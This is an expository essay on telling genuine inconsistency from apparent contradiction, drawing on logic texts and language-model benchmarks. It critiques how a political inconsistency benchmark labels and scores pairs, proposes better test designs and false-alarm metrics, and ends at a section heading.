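# Can language models tell real inconsistency from positions that only look contradictory?

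## When two positions conflict and when they only seem to

Two statements are inconsistent if they cannot both be true. In everyday argument, people use the word more widely, to accuse someone of holding two positions that conflict. Some of these accusations are right, but others fail because a word has two meanings or a rule has an exception, which makes the positions compatible. Logicians have studied such charges since Aristotle. More recently, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have tried to build programs that detect inconsistency in text. They now mostly test large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose.

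Two positions are in *genuine conflict* when a person cannot consistently hold both, given background assumptions that the person accepts. They are in *apparent conflict* when they look incompatible but a person can hold both after drawing a relevant distinction. This *reconciling distinction* may be a difference in sense, scope, time, circumstance or kind of claim. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her daily chore is to buy coffee for her coworkers.

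### What counts as a conflict

In the strict sense, two statements contradict each other when exactly one of them must be true. "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ann is not taller than Ben" are contradictories. "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ann is shorter than Ben" are only *contraries*, because they cannot both be true but are both false if the two are the same height. Carveth Read, in *Logic*, says people commonly make the mistake of concluding that A is shorter than B when they learn that A is not taller. The same mistake leads people to wrongly accuse others of inconsistency. A voter who opposes raising a tax has not thereby supported lowering it, so she can oppose the cut as well without contradicting herself.

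Most charges of inconsistency depend on background assumptions, the unstated facts and principles behind the two positions. Positions A and B conflict relative to background assumptions K when A and B could both be true on their own, but A, B and K cannot all be true. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) give the example of a party that promises extensive social benefits and also promises to lower all taxes. These promises conflict relative to K if K is "the only way to fund new benefits is to raise taxes". But Sagimbayeva and colleagues point out that a government can also borrow, and a party that plans to borrow rejects K.

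So the person accused can reject K instead of dropping A or B, and the accuser has to state K and show that the other side accepts it. K should also be compatible with A alone and with B alone. If K already rules out A, then B is irrelevant to the dispute. Aristotle required accusers to meet a similar standard. In a proper refutation, as Woods explains in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* (2007), every premise is something the opponent has conceded or is obviously committed to by those concessions. Woods adds that people seldom argue this way because it is slow, and that they instead fill in premises from what they take to be common knowledge. In doing so, they can rely on a K that the other person never accepted.

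A *value tension* is weaker than any of these. Sagimbayeva and colleagues pair a vote for stricter data privacy rules with work on very precise targeted advertising, which usually depends on a lot of user data. They also pair the view that family deserves special protection with the view that parents should pay for daycare. They count both pairs as inconsistent, at the mild end of a scale that starts with flat contradiction. Yet a politician can hold both positions in either pair. For example, someone might want to protect families through tax relief and still have parents pay for daycare. The positions in each pair pull in opposite directions on a value, which is a good reason to ask the politician about them but not to announce a contradiction.

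*Practical inconsistency* is a clash between what someone says and what they do, and is the usual reason for calling someone a hypocrite. Woods discusses a smoker, Harry, who argues that no one should smoke. Someone who points at Harry's cigarette may be questioning what his position really is (perhaps he only means that no one should smoke to excess); whether his argument is strong enough to move a reasonable person, given that it has not moved him; or whether he is sincere. These doubts are all fair, but none of them shows that smoking is harmless.

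An honest change of mind is not a conflict, even when the old and new statements contradict each other, because the person no longer holds the old position. But someone who still claims credit for the old position among old supporters holds both. Sagimbayeva and colleagues write that changing one's views is not inherently bad and is often unavoidable. In their test, they set aside changes of mind by assuming that the same speaker made both statements on the same day.

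### Contradiction as a label for programs

Research on language models mostly approaches these questions through a task called *natural language inference* (NLI). The program receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for the relation between them. If the premise is "Two women are hugging", the hypothesis "Some people are hugging" is labeled *entailment*, because anyone who reads the premise would infer it. "The women are sisters" is labeled *neutral*, and "Nobody is touching anybody" is labeled *contradiction*.

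The last label, contradiction, has a looser meaning here than in logic. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) rejected the strict definition, under which no possible world makes both texts true, as too narrow to be useful. They proposed that two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Their example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each could have sold the other a boat, but readers take the sentences to clash, so the pair is labelled a contradiction. Chan and colleagues still use this definition in 2026. In *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023) use a stricter wording, that the statements "cannot possibly be true at the same time", but concede that judging this involves some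 subjectivity.

The looser definition invites a mistake that the logician Richard Whately described in *Elements of Logic*, first published in 1826. If the odds are ten to one against a man having strong reasoning powers, and ten to one against his having exquisite taste, the odds against his having both are about a hundred to one, even if the two gifts are unrelated. People notice that the combination is rare and infer that the gifts are incompatible. Two positions therefore don't conflict just because they are unlikely to both be true. In the boat example, the conflict depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same sale, in which case they cannot both be true. If there may have been two sales, the first sentence is hardly any evidence against the second.

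De Marneffe and colleagues make that assumption explicit by requiring that two texts concern the same event to count as contradictory. They built a detector and ran it on 800 pairs of texts, 80 of them contradictions. With no check for a shared event, 55 percent of the pairs it labeled contradictory actually were. A crude check raised the figure to 61 percent, and the detector still found the same third of the contradictions. Their harder examples show how much knowledge of the world a good check needs. In one pair, one text places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and the other places it in Washington. These conflict because he was assassinated only once. In another pair, one text reports a deadly bombing of an Iraqi army convoy near Beiji on a Friday, and the other reports a deadly attack by gunmen on a convoy near Adhaim on the Saturday. The places differ here too, but such attacks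 were common enough at the time that the reports probably concern separate events.

An NLI label of contradiction also doesn't always mean that someone is being inconsistent. De Marneffe and colleagues label a pair contradictory when it reports clashing accounts from different sources, such as eyewitnesses who said that a man jumped over a ticket barrier and leaked documents that suggested he walked in casually. This is sensible for an analyst who wants to find disagreements, but it doesn't support a charge of inconsistency, because no single person holds both accounts.

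Pielka and colleagues unintentionally give a good example of an apparent conflict. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to invent new types of contradiction with examples, and they present one of the results, "temporal mismatch", as a success. In the example, a film came out two months ago and its actors are now shooting the sequel. These two statements are compatible, since a sequel is normally shot after the first film comes out.

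### Distinctions that reconcile

The differences that most often dissolve an apparent conflict are these.

- Different referent: one text puts a moon's diameter at about 25 miles and another at 5,100 kilometres, but the first means Pluto's moon and the second means Titan (an example from de Marneffe and colleagues).
- Different sense of a word: "Caesar was a great man" and "Caesar was not a great man" are compatible if the first speaker means ability and splendid deeds and the second means unselfish patriotism.
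- Scope or exception: a café bans dogs and welcomes guide dogs.
- Time: the shop is open, said at noon, and the shop is shut, said at midnight.
- Changed circumstances: a finance minister promises not to borrow, and then borrows heavily when a pandemic arrives.
- A defeasible reason versus a final verdict: breaking a promise is wrong, and you should break your promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital.
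- What is moral versus what should be law: it is wrong to lie to your friends, and the police should have no business with people who do.

The Caesar case comes from Whately, who notes that two people could think exactly alike of Caesar's character and still disagree about the word. Mill's *A System of Logic* describes the corresponding fault in reasoning, where a term has one sense in the premises and another in the conclusion. Someone alleging inconsistency can make the same mistake by quoting a word twice and wrongly assuming that it meant the same thing both times.

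Scope includes the difference between "each" and "all" as well as listed exceptions. In Whately's example, a man can truthfully say of every charity that he has no duty to support that one in particular, and still have a duty to give to charity. These claims are compatible, but he may not treat the lack of a duty to any particular charity as a reason to drop the duty to give, as Whately accuses people of doing.

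A "defeasible" reason always counts for something but can be outweighed. *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* defends general rules that hold most of the time, other things being equal, and notes that philosophers now tend to call them *pro tanto*. People seldom say "other things being equal", so a listener can easily mistake a reason for a final judgment. Much of what looks like moral inconsistency may come from that omission.

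It is easy to confuse differences in time, changed circumstances and a change of mind, as the German Greens' position on arms deliveries shows. The party had long rejected deliveries to war and crisis zones, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its leader refused to back down on deliveries to Ukraine. The invasion did not by itself make Ukraine an exception, because the old position was about war zones. Either the party had always meant to exempt countries under attack, or it changed its mind. Sagimbayeva and colleagues take the second view and say that the party abandoned its opposition. If the party had always intended the exemption, the two positions were compatible from the start. Under either explanation, it need not have held two conflicting positions at once.

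### The hunter and the meat-eater

In Whately's best-known example of a charge of inconsistency, a hunter accused of barbarity for killing harmless hares or trout for amusement replies to the critic, "why do you feed on the flesh of animals?"

The critic has said one thing and done another, which is not yet a contradiction. To show a contradiction, the hunter has to infer a position from what the critic ate for dinner and connect it with the critic's complaint. The full argument needs three parts.

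- A: It is wrong to kill a harmless animal purely for pleasure.
- B: There is nothing wrong with my eating meat.
- K: I could live well without meat, so when I eat it I share in the killing of an animal purely for pleasure, and sharing in a wrongful killing is wrong too.

These cannot all be true. The critic has only ever stated A, and several kinds of critic can escape.

Two positions conflict when accepting one means denying the other. A critic of meat-eating who admits "I eat meat, and I shouldn't" is saying something awkward, but their beliefs don't contradict each other. They have a bad habit, and their behavior is still inconsistent with what they believe.

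Others reject K. In Whately's day the usual answer was that people kill animals for food out of necessity. Whately calls this a palpable falsehood, since a large part of mankind lives in health without meat. It does fail as a general answer, though someone who really has nothing else to eat may give it honestly. A critic who thinks the evil of hunting lies in enjoying the kill has a better ground for rejecting K, because the hunter wants the chase and the death, while the diner wants a meal and would be just as pleased if the same dish had required no killing. This critic always objected to taking pleasure in killing, so A was too broad from the beginning. Augustus De Morgan took up the example in *Formal Logic* in 1847 and, as Hitchcock reports in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argued that the two cases are not really parallel.

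A critic who objects to the animal's suffering has a harder time showing that their position is consistent, because the purpose of the killing doesn't change what the animal suffers. Hitchcock quotes a letter in which an angry Newfoundlander complains that opponents of the seal hunt buy pork chops, even though the approved way of slaughtering pigs is far less humane than the killing of a young seal. If those opponents object to the cruelty of the method, replying that pork is food doesn't answer the complaint.

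Whately suspects that most critics have no principle to offer. He thinks they enjoy good food and happen not to care for field sports, and that this true reason is "one which they do not like to assign". A critic who has no other reason either accepts K or has no ground for refusing it, so the two positions really do conflict.

Even then, the hunter's reply proves something only about this critic. Whately holds that it shifts the burden of proof "not unjustly", and Hitchcock agrees, so the meat-eating critic must now give a relevant difference between killing for food and killing for sport. But both practices may still be wrong. A letter in The Spectator in February 1885 makes the same point about hunters who opposed vivisection (experiments on living animals). The writer grants that the sportsman may be inconsistent, "but that does not make vivisection one whit better".

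### Telling a distinction from an excuse

No two cases are exactly alike, so someone accused of inconsistency can always find a difference to point to. Whately describes two opposite mistakes. The first is to treat two cases as parallel when they differ in the very point on which the argument depends. For example, people argued that educating everybody would make everybody idle, because some men of humble origin thought themselves above hard work once they were educated. But education makes a man proud because it sets him apart, and it cannot do that when everyone has it. The second mistake is to reject a sound parallel because of a difference that does not matter. Someone who cites such a difference to defend two conflicting positions is only making an excuse.

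A relevant distinction is one the holder would have reason to draw even if nobody had accused them of inconsistency. For example, someone who eats meat but opposes hunting may say they are disgusted by people enjoying a kill. This distinction qualifies because people feel the same disgust at a child who torments insects, which involves neither hunting nor eating meat. It does not matter when the holder first put the distinction into words, because many people only work out what they think when challenged, and a late explanation can be true.

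The holder must also accept what the distinction implies in other cases. Whately's meat-eaters, when they could no longer argue that eating meat was necessary, sometimes claimed that animals would overrun the earth if people did not eat them. Whately replies that this would not excuse eating fish, and that the same reasoning would justify Swift's satirical proposal to keep down the population of Ireland by having the poor sell their babies as food. The critic who objects to pleasure in killing can be tested in the same way. That critic should also object to fishing for fun, and should have little objection to a hunter who dislikes the killing and does it to fill the freezer. If the critic rejects either conclusion, the distinction is probably not the real basis for the critic's positions.

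The distinction that reconciles two positions also has to be one the holder accepts. If a bystander reconciles them with a theory the holder would reject, that shows only that somebody could hold both. Aristotle's rule limits the accuser to premises the other side concedes, and it seems fair to limit the defender in the same way.

Sometimes a new argument for a position contradicts it. Whately describes critics who blamed the general decline of mathematics on a university's neglect of the subject. When they could not show that the university was neglecting it, they argued instead that the university had never been famous for mathematicians. Whately observes that, in that case, the university could not have caused the decline.

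These checks leave room for judgement. A distinction can have a good reason behind it and still give odd results in one or two cases, and reasonable people will disagree about whether someone who draws it should abandon or refine it.

### Charitable reading and its limit

An interpreter who follows the *principle of charity* prefers a reading on which the speaker makes sense, if the words allow one. Chan and colleagues trace the principle to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, and link it with Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Some American courts similarly read the provisions of a statute or contract so that they agree with one another whenever possible.

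The best argument for charity is that it is usually more accurate. People often leave out exceptions and qualifications, and few believe flat contradictions, so a reading that produces one is often a misreading. In Whately's day, for example, "Protestant ascendancy" had become a party slogan. Someone who refused to toast it was refusing the measures that the party had attached to it, and Whately called it "a gross Fallacy" to conclude that he was hostile to Protestant ascendancy in the literal sense. An uncharitable reader also risks committing the straw man fallacy, which Walton, quoting the philosopher Trudy Govier, describes as misrepresenting a claim and then announcing that one has refuted it. Whately thought the practice offensive as well as mistaken, because it can attribute opinions to people who abhor them.

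Charitable interpretation has a limit because it is easy to invent stories that reconcile two positions. Chan and colleagues, who test how well models can write such stories, imagine a friend who says he loves French food but avoids the local French restaurants. Perhaps he only likes it home-cooked, or perhaps he cannot afford the restaurants and does not want to admit it. Either story removes the conflict, but they describe him quite differently, and nothing he has said favours one over the other. Each story shows that the two facts *can* fit together, but we need evidence about him to learn whether they do. Walton makes a related point about argument in general. We can define a person's position in the abstract as a running list of their commitments, but finding out what it amounts to in a particular case is a separate task.

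A charitable reading also commits the speaker to the position it attributes to him. If Harry meant only that no one should smoke to excess, his own occasional cigarette doesn't contradict his view. But he has then given up the claim that no one should smoke, and he can't use it later against someone else who smokes one a day. If he insists on the broad claim whenever he criticises others and retreats to the narrow one whenever they criticise him, a charitable reading can't make him consistent. When the speaker is available, the simplest course is to ask. Sagimbayeva and colleagues envisage automatic detection helping journalists find the statements that a politician should explain to the public.

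## Choosing labels and settling the right answers

To test whether a model can tell real conflicts from apparent ones, researchers need pairs of positions, labels for them, and a way to decide which label is right for each pair. The political benchmark of 698 statement pairs by Sagimbayeva and colleagues is a good one to study. They publish their instructions and every annotator's labels, so readers can trace where the right answers came from. Some of their choices also make an apparent conflict very hard to record.

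### Where the pairs came from

Most of the statements come from two websites that help voters decide how to vote. Wahl-O-Mat, from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, presents 38 political statements before an election and compares the user's answers with the parties' official answers of "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" (*GermanPartiesQA*, 2024). Many parties add a comment to explain an answer. Smartvote is a similar Swiss site, and Sagimbayeva and colleagues used an existing collection of 67,000 comments that Swiss candidates made there on more than 150 issues.

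Much of the pairing is easy because the parties say which side they are on. Sagimbayeva and colleagues made consistent pairs by matching a Wahl-O-Mat statement with a comment from a party that agreed with it, and flat contradictions by using a comment from a party that disagreed. For unrelated pairs, they drew two statements at random. Two of the researchers then read each of these pairs and redrew any that were connected.

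This method doesn't always work as intended. One Wahl-O-Mat statement holds that public universities in Saxony should still be allowed to do military research. A party that disagreed commented that the military has no place in schools of any kind. The party clearly rejects the statement, but its comment doesn't contradict it, since someone could want to keep soldiers out of schools and still let universities do the research.

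Weaker kinds of conflict took more work. Sagimbayeva and colleagues had language models search the statements for inconsistent pairs, write a statement that clashed with a given one, or invent both. They rejected many of the results as repetitive or too simple and kept about 80 pairs that models had written. They also searched the German web for phrases like "contradicts itself" next to party names, which was slow and turned up little. They made about 50 pairs from the reports they found and from sources like petitions, then used about 30 of these for instructions and practice. So at most about 20 of the benchmark's 698 pairs come from complaints that somebody had made in public.

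Finally, they removed the names of parties and places to reduce bias. But a name is often the best evidence of which background assumptions the speaker accepts. For example, promises of higher benefits and lower taxes can fit together if the party plans to borrow, but a reader who doesn't know which party made them has to guess at its plans.

### Five labels

Annotators chose among five labels for each pair, and the label with the most votes became the right answer, regardless of how the pair was built.

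| Label | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface contradiction | If one is true the other is false, and the wording alone shows it | Supporting the yellow party; being against the yellow party | 183 |
| Factual inconsistency | One challenges the truth of the other, given knowledge of the world | Wanting to switch to renewable energy; planning 120 coal plants for next year | 122 |
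| Indirect inconsistency | Neither directly challenges the other, but they go in opposite directions on some value | Leading disarmament talks; raising benefits for army volunteers | 179 |
| Consistent | If one is true, the other is likely to be true too | Liking classical music; going to a classical concert today | 96 |
| Unrelated | The truth of one does not affect the other | Sick leave by phone call; left-leaning bias in public broadcasting | 118 |

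Three of these labels count as "inconsistent", and together they cover 484 pairs, or 69 percent, but not all of them describe genuine conflicts. Indirect inconsistency is what the previous section called a value tension. For example, a government can negotiate over disarmament and also pay its volunteers better. Factual inconsistency covers pairs that conflict only if the speaker accepts some background assumption, which each annotator has to supply. A model could therefore score well on "inconsistent" without distinguishing positions that nobody can consistently hold together from positions that are only in tension.

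The annotation guide also orders the labels, from unrelated through consistent, indirect and factual to surface contradiction, and annotators who were torn between two labels had to choose the one nearer to surface contradiction. That is reasonable for a journalist who would rather check too many pairs than too few. But it makes the right answers lean toward conflict, because an annotator who can't decide between "consistent" and "indirect inconsistency" must choose the latter.

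### How far the annotators agreed

Sagimbayeva and colleagues recruited 12 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and later discarded the answers of one who seemed inattentive. The other 11 described their politics as ranging from left-wing to rather right-leaning. Each person labeled 350 pairs, and every pair got at least five labels.

Simply counting how often annotators agree can mislead, because people who label at random agree some of the time too. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

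$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. Alpha is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of Meg and Owen, who each mark the same ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their alpha is only 0.095, because most of their marks are 0 and by chance they would disagree on about 4.4 items, slightly more than the 4 they do disagree on.

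With the three kinds of inconsistency merged into one class, Sagimbayeva and colleagues found an alpha of 0.507, which means their annotators disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. If the individual labels were spread over the three remaining classes roughly as the final ones are, any two annotators agreed about three times in four, compared with slightly more than half the time by chance. For all five classes alpha was 0.528, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second comes from an *ordinal* version of the measure, which counts disagreements between neighboring labels less than those between distant ones.

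Agreement is not much better with three classes, even though merging the kinds of inconsistency removes every dispute about which kind a pair shows. Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless, as when one person calls a pair consistent and another calls it unrelated. But 69 percent of the pairs are in the inconsistent class, so much of the disagreement is probably about whether there is a conflict at all.

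By mistake, some participants labeled the same pairs more than once, 190 pairs in all, which let Sagimbayeva and colleagues compare each person's first two answers. When people changed their answer, they mostly switched from one kind of inconsistency to another, most often from factual to indirect. This is partly to be expected, because three of the five labels are kinds of inconsistency, but it still suggests that individuals are steadier about whether a pair conflicts than about how it conflicts. So when two people disagree on whether a pair conflicts, they may be reading it differently, not just losing concentration.

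In about 16 percent of the pairs, or roughly 110, two or more labels tied for the most votes, and Sagimbayeva and colleagues picked one of the tied labels at random as the right answer.

### What the models scored

Sagimbayeva and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and a large and a small Llama model from Meta. Each model labeled every pair five times, and its most frequent label counted as its answer.

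They compare the best models by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which takes one label at a time. For the label "inconsistent", a model can be right in two ways, by flagging an inconsistent pair (a true positive, TP) or by clearing one that isn't (a true negative, TN). It can also be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* (a false positive, FP) is a verdict of conflict on a compatible pair, and a *miss* (a false negative, FN) is a verdict of no conflict on a pair that does conflict. The coefficient combines all four counts:

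$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right, and tossing a coin gives 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it for sets in which one class is much larger than the other, as in this benchmark, because more popular measures can greatly overstate performance on them. A program that answered "inconsistent" every time would be right on 69 percent of the pairs here and get an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, since F1 ignores true negatives, but its MCC would be 0.

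| MCC | Unrelated | Consistent | Inconsistent | Indirect | Factual | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.548 | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.525 | 0.707 | 0.633 | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.388 |
| Individual humans | 0.503 | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.418 |
| Resampled humans | 0.727 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.591 | 0.573 | 0.675 |

The first three columns are for the three-class setting, and the last three are for the kinds of inconsistency in the five-class setting. A model that found 436 of the 484 inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged 60 of the other 214 would have an MCC of 0.63, about what Llama 70B scored. Both models and the individual humans did much worse at naming the kind of inconsistency. Llama 70B overused "indirect" and GPT-3.5 Turbo overused "factual", so each caught most of the pairs that belonged under that label but also applied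 it to many that should have had another.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues conclude that models are in general as good as humans at detecting inconsistencies. The scores in the table support this, but the comparison is biased against the humans. The researchers score each annotator against the majority label of the others. Suppose that two people say "factual", two say "indirect" and one says "surface". For each person who said "factual", the majority label among the others is "indirect", so that person is marked wrong. The reverse happens to each person who said "indirect", and the person who said "surface" is marked wrong too. All five humans score zero on this pair, while a model that answers "factual" is marked right two or three times out of five. The models also had five attempts at each pair, while the humans' scores are based on one.

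The bottom row estimates the best score anyone could reach, given how much the annotators disagreed. Sagimbayeva and colleagues simulated new panels by drawing labels at random, with replacement, from the existing ones. They write that they then compared each simulated majority with a single held-out label. But MCC is the same whichever side is treated as the truth, so this comparison should give about the same score as the individual humans got, or slightly less, and the simulated panels score far higher. More likely, they compared the simulated majorities with the real one. In that case, the simulated panels probably agree with the real panel more than a panel of different people would, because they consist of the same people. The true ceiling may therefore be lower than the table suggests, and the models closer to it.

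The newest of the four models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun on the leading models of 2026. Those would very likely do better, but it is hard to say by how much, because disagreement among the annotators limits how well any model can predict these labels. Once a model reaches that limit, it loses marks for departing from the majority whether it made a mistake or noticed something the majority overlooked.

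### A pair with no label to fit it

Assuming that one speaker made both statements on the same day makes the task easier, but it excludes time and changed circumstances, two of the most common reasons why positions that look incompatible are not. It also excludes much of what politicians mean by consistency. In *'To thine own self be true'*, Friedman and Kampf analyzed 194 remarks about consistency by Israeli politicians and found that it involves fitting beliefs, words and deeds to one another and to the outside world across time and place. The models may not have worked under the same assumption as the humans, because the prompt that Sagimbayeva and colleagues print attributes the statements to a political party but doesn't specify that they were made on the same day. It also omits the rule for doubtful cases.

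Two statements from the same day can still differ in other ways that make them compatible. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) states Aristotle's principle that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to a thing "at the same time and in the same respect". The benchmark holds the time fixed but has no label for two statements that describe a thing in different respects.

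This gap affects the German Greens' position on arms deliveries most. Sagimbayeva and colleagues quote the party's rejection of deliveries to war zones but leave out the sentence just before it, which they print only in an appendix. In that sentence, the party supports every country's right to self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Anyone who wants to know whether the party always meant to exempt countries under attack would want to read it, although supporting a right to self-defense is not the same as promising weapons, and the party may have seen no connection.

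The annotators' guide reduces the case further, to someone who opposes sending weapons to war zones and votes to send 50 tanks to a country that was attacked. It presents this as a surface contradiction and explains that anyone can see it from the two statements alone. By the guide's definition, the second statement would then have to be false whenever the first is true. Yet plenty of people oppose sending arms to war zones in general but make an exception for a country that has been invaded.

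An annotator who thinks of this exception has no label that fits it. "Consistent" is for pairs where one statement makes the other likely, and opposing arms deliveries hardly makes a vote for tanks likely. "Unrelated" is for statements with no bearing on each other, but these plainly are related. The rule for doubtful cases then favors a stronger label, so the pair is labeled inconsistent, and a model that correctly explained the exception would lose the point.

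Asking two questions about each pair would be better: do the positions seem to clash, and could one person consistently hold both, given the assumptions printed with the pair? A genuine conflict gets a yes and then a no, while an apparent conflict gets two yeses. Many value tensions would also get two yeses, so a test that includes them should mark them separately.

### Votes and written arguments

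New questions don't help much without a sound way to settle the answers. Sagimbayeva and colleagues used a majority vote, arguing that the people who will use such a system should define what they care about. For some purposes they are right. A party that wants to know whether voters will see a contradiction in its program should ask voters. Readers also catch meanings that an item's writer never thought of, and the split in their votes is informative, which is why the ChaosNLI project collected a hundred labels for each of its NLI pairs.

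A majority vote is a poor way to find out whether two positions can be held together. One good distinction is enough to show that they can, but if only one annotator in five thinks of it, that annotator is outvoted. The other four might change their minds if they heard the reason. Sagimbayeva and colleagues collected 334 short explanations covering 237 pairs, but they used the majority of the original labels and did not have annotators discuss the reasons and vote again.

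Replacing people with models makes voting cheaper but doesn't remove this problem. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for privacy policies that promise one thing and describe another, and accepted a contradiction when most of a panel of three models confirmed it. No human expert checked the verdicts, so nobody knows how many are correct. When Brackin repeated the study with three different models and some other changes, the same kinds of statements clashed again. But one of the main findings, that most contradictions concerned sharing data with third parties, depended on which models were on the panel. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) checked by hand 120 contradictions that models had reported in privacy policies and found that only 18 were real.

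Another option is to plant inconsistencies in documents. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, experts inserted an inconsistency by hand into long technical documents from their own fields, and the best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5, found 64 percent of them. Researchers know that the planted conflict is there, but the rest of the document may contain others. On 50 research papers GPT-5 made 196 suggestions, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be legitimate inconsistencies that the papers' own authors had missed. If only the planted errors had counted as correct, those 136 would have been scored as false alarms.

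An item writer can instead settle the answer with a written argument. For a genuine conflict, the writer lists the two positions and the background assumptions, checks that the assumptions are compatible with each position alone, and then derives a contradiction step by step. For an apparent conflict, the writer states the distinction that reconciles the positions and describes a sensible person who holds both because of it. Anyone can then check the answer, even if few people saw it unaided. Graders can also use the argument to assess a model's reasons, not only its verdict.

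This method is slow, and because the writer chooses the assumptions, anything the writer overlooks becomes a mistake in the test. Spelling out every assumption also makes the items sound less like real disputes, where people leave most assumptions unsaid. And an argument can be valid even though most readers take one of its sentences to mean something the writer didn't intend. Readers are good at catching this last problem, so it seems best to base the right answer on the argument and ask readers to look for flaws in it. If a reader who has seen the argument can still describe a reasonable speaker for whom it fails, the writer should fix the item or drop it.

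### One item in three versions

The following item pairs one statement about advertising with three versions of a statement about free speech. The instructions would say that one person holds both views now, as final verdicts.

Advertising: "The government should ban false claims in drug advertisements."

- Plain version: "The government should protect free speech."
- "Including" version: "The government should protect free speech, including the right to make false claims in any advertisement."
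- "Excluding" version: "The government should protect free speech, excluding the right to make false claims in any advertisement."

In the plain version, the two positions only appear to conflict. Someone can value free speech as the freedom to argue, report and criticize, and regard a false claim about a drug as a kind of fraud. The same person probably accepts laws against perjury and rigged scales, so the distinction isn't made up for this case. It also commits them to supporting bans on equally dangerous false claims in advertisements for other goods.

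The added clause in the "including" version makes the conflict genuine. The speaker now wants the government to protect the right to make false claims in drug advertisements, but the advertising statement calls for a ban on those claims. The argument needs only two background assumptions, that drug advertisements are advertisements and that a government can't both protect the right to do something and ban it. Both are consistent with either statement alone, and few people would reject them. Without the instruction about final verdicts, the speaker could reply that the right exists but public health outweighs it.

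The "excluding" version is a control. In the "including" version, the free-speech statement is longer and shares several words with the advertising statement, and a program could detect either difference without understanding the clause. The "excluding" version is the same length and differs by only one word, but it removes even the appearance of a conflict.

Brackin notes that NLI models do take such shortcuts, exploiting overlapping words and accidental patterns in how people wrote the test items. In the political benchmark, a program could probably recognize many unrelated pairs just because the two statements, drawn at random, are about different subjects. In the matched item, all three versions share a subject, so a model that has only learned that "free speech" and "ban" tend to oppose each other will give the same answer to all three and get at least one wrong. Scoring can penalize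 this by giving credit only when all three answers are correct. Guessing at random between "conflict" and "compatible" gets a single version right half the time but all three only one time in eight, and a model that always answers "conflict" never gets all three right.

A model could still learn that "including" signals a conflict. Changing "ban" to "allow" in the advertising statement would not fix this, because "excluding" still wouldn't produce a conflict. A government can allow false claims without protecting anyone's right to make them. A different subject works better. "All shops should be free to open on Sundays, excluding bakeries" conflicts with "Bakeries should be free to open on Sundays", and with "including" the two statements agree.

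## Counting false alarms as well as misses

A model that calls every pair a conflict gets a perfect score on a test that counts only misses, even though it can't tell genuine conflicts from apparent ones. The same is true of a model that calls every pair compatible when the test counts only false alarms. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of error but doesn't show how many there are of each. This matters most when genuine conflicts are rare, as they probably are in most of what people say and write.

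### Why one figure hides the ability

Suppose a newspaper runs a detector on 1,000 pairs of statements by politicians, and 50 of the pairs genuinely conflict. The detector catches 90 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the compatible pairs.

| | Reported as conflict | Reported as compatible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine conflict | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Compatible | 95 | 855 | 950 |

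*Recall* is the share of genuine conflicts that the detector reports, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32 percent. If the newspaper printed every report, about two in three of its accusations would be false. Accuracy is misleading here, because the detector scores 90 percent while one that never reports a conflict would score 95 percent. The MCC ranks the two more sensibly, at about 0.50 for the first and 0 for the second.

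Precision depends on how common conflicts are. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $p$ is the share of pairs that are genuine conflicts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision rises from 32 percent when 5 percent of pairs are conflicts to 90 percent when half are, and to 95 percent when 69 percent are, as in the political benchmark. High precision on a benchmark full of conflicts is therefore weak evidence that the detector would do well on ordinary text. For nine in ten of the newspaper's reports to be correct, the detector could raise only 5 false alarms on the 950 compatible pairs, a rate of about half a percent.

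The scores also depend on what the compatible pairs are like. Suppose that 900 of the 950 are about plainly different subjects and 50 are apparent conflicts, which look contradictory but are not. A detector that reports every pair that looks like a conflict would catch all 50 genuine ones and raise 50 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 95 percent, its precision 50 percent and its MCC 0.69, all better than the first detector's. Yet it would be wrong about every apparent conflict, so it would have no ability to tell apparent conflicts from genuine ones. Only the false-alarm rate on apparent conflicts alone would show this, and few tests report it.

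### False alarms on texts about different things

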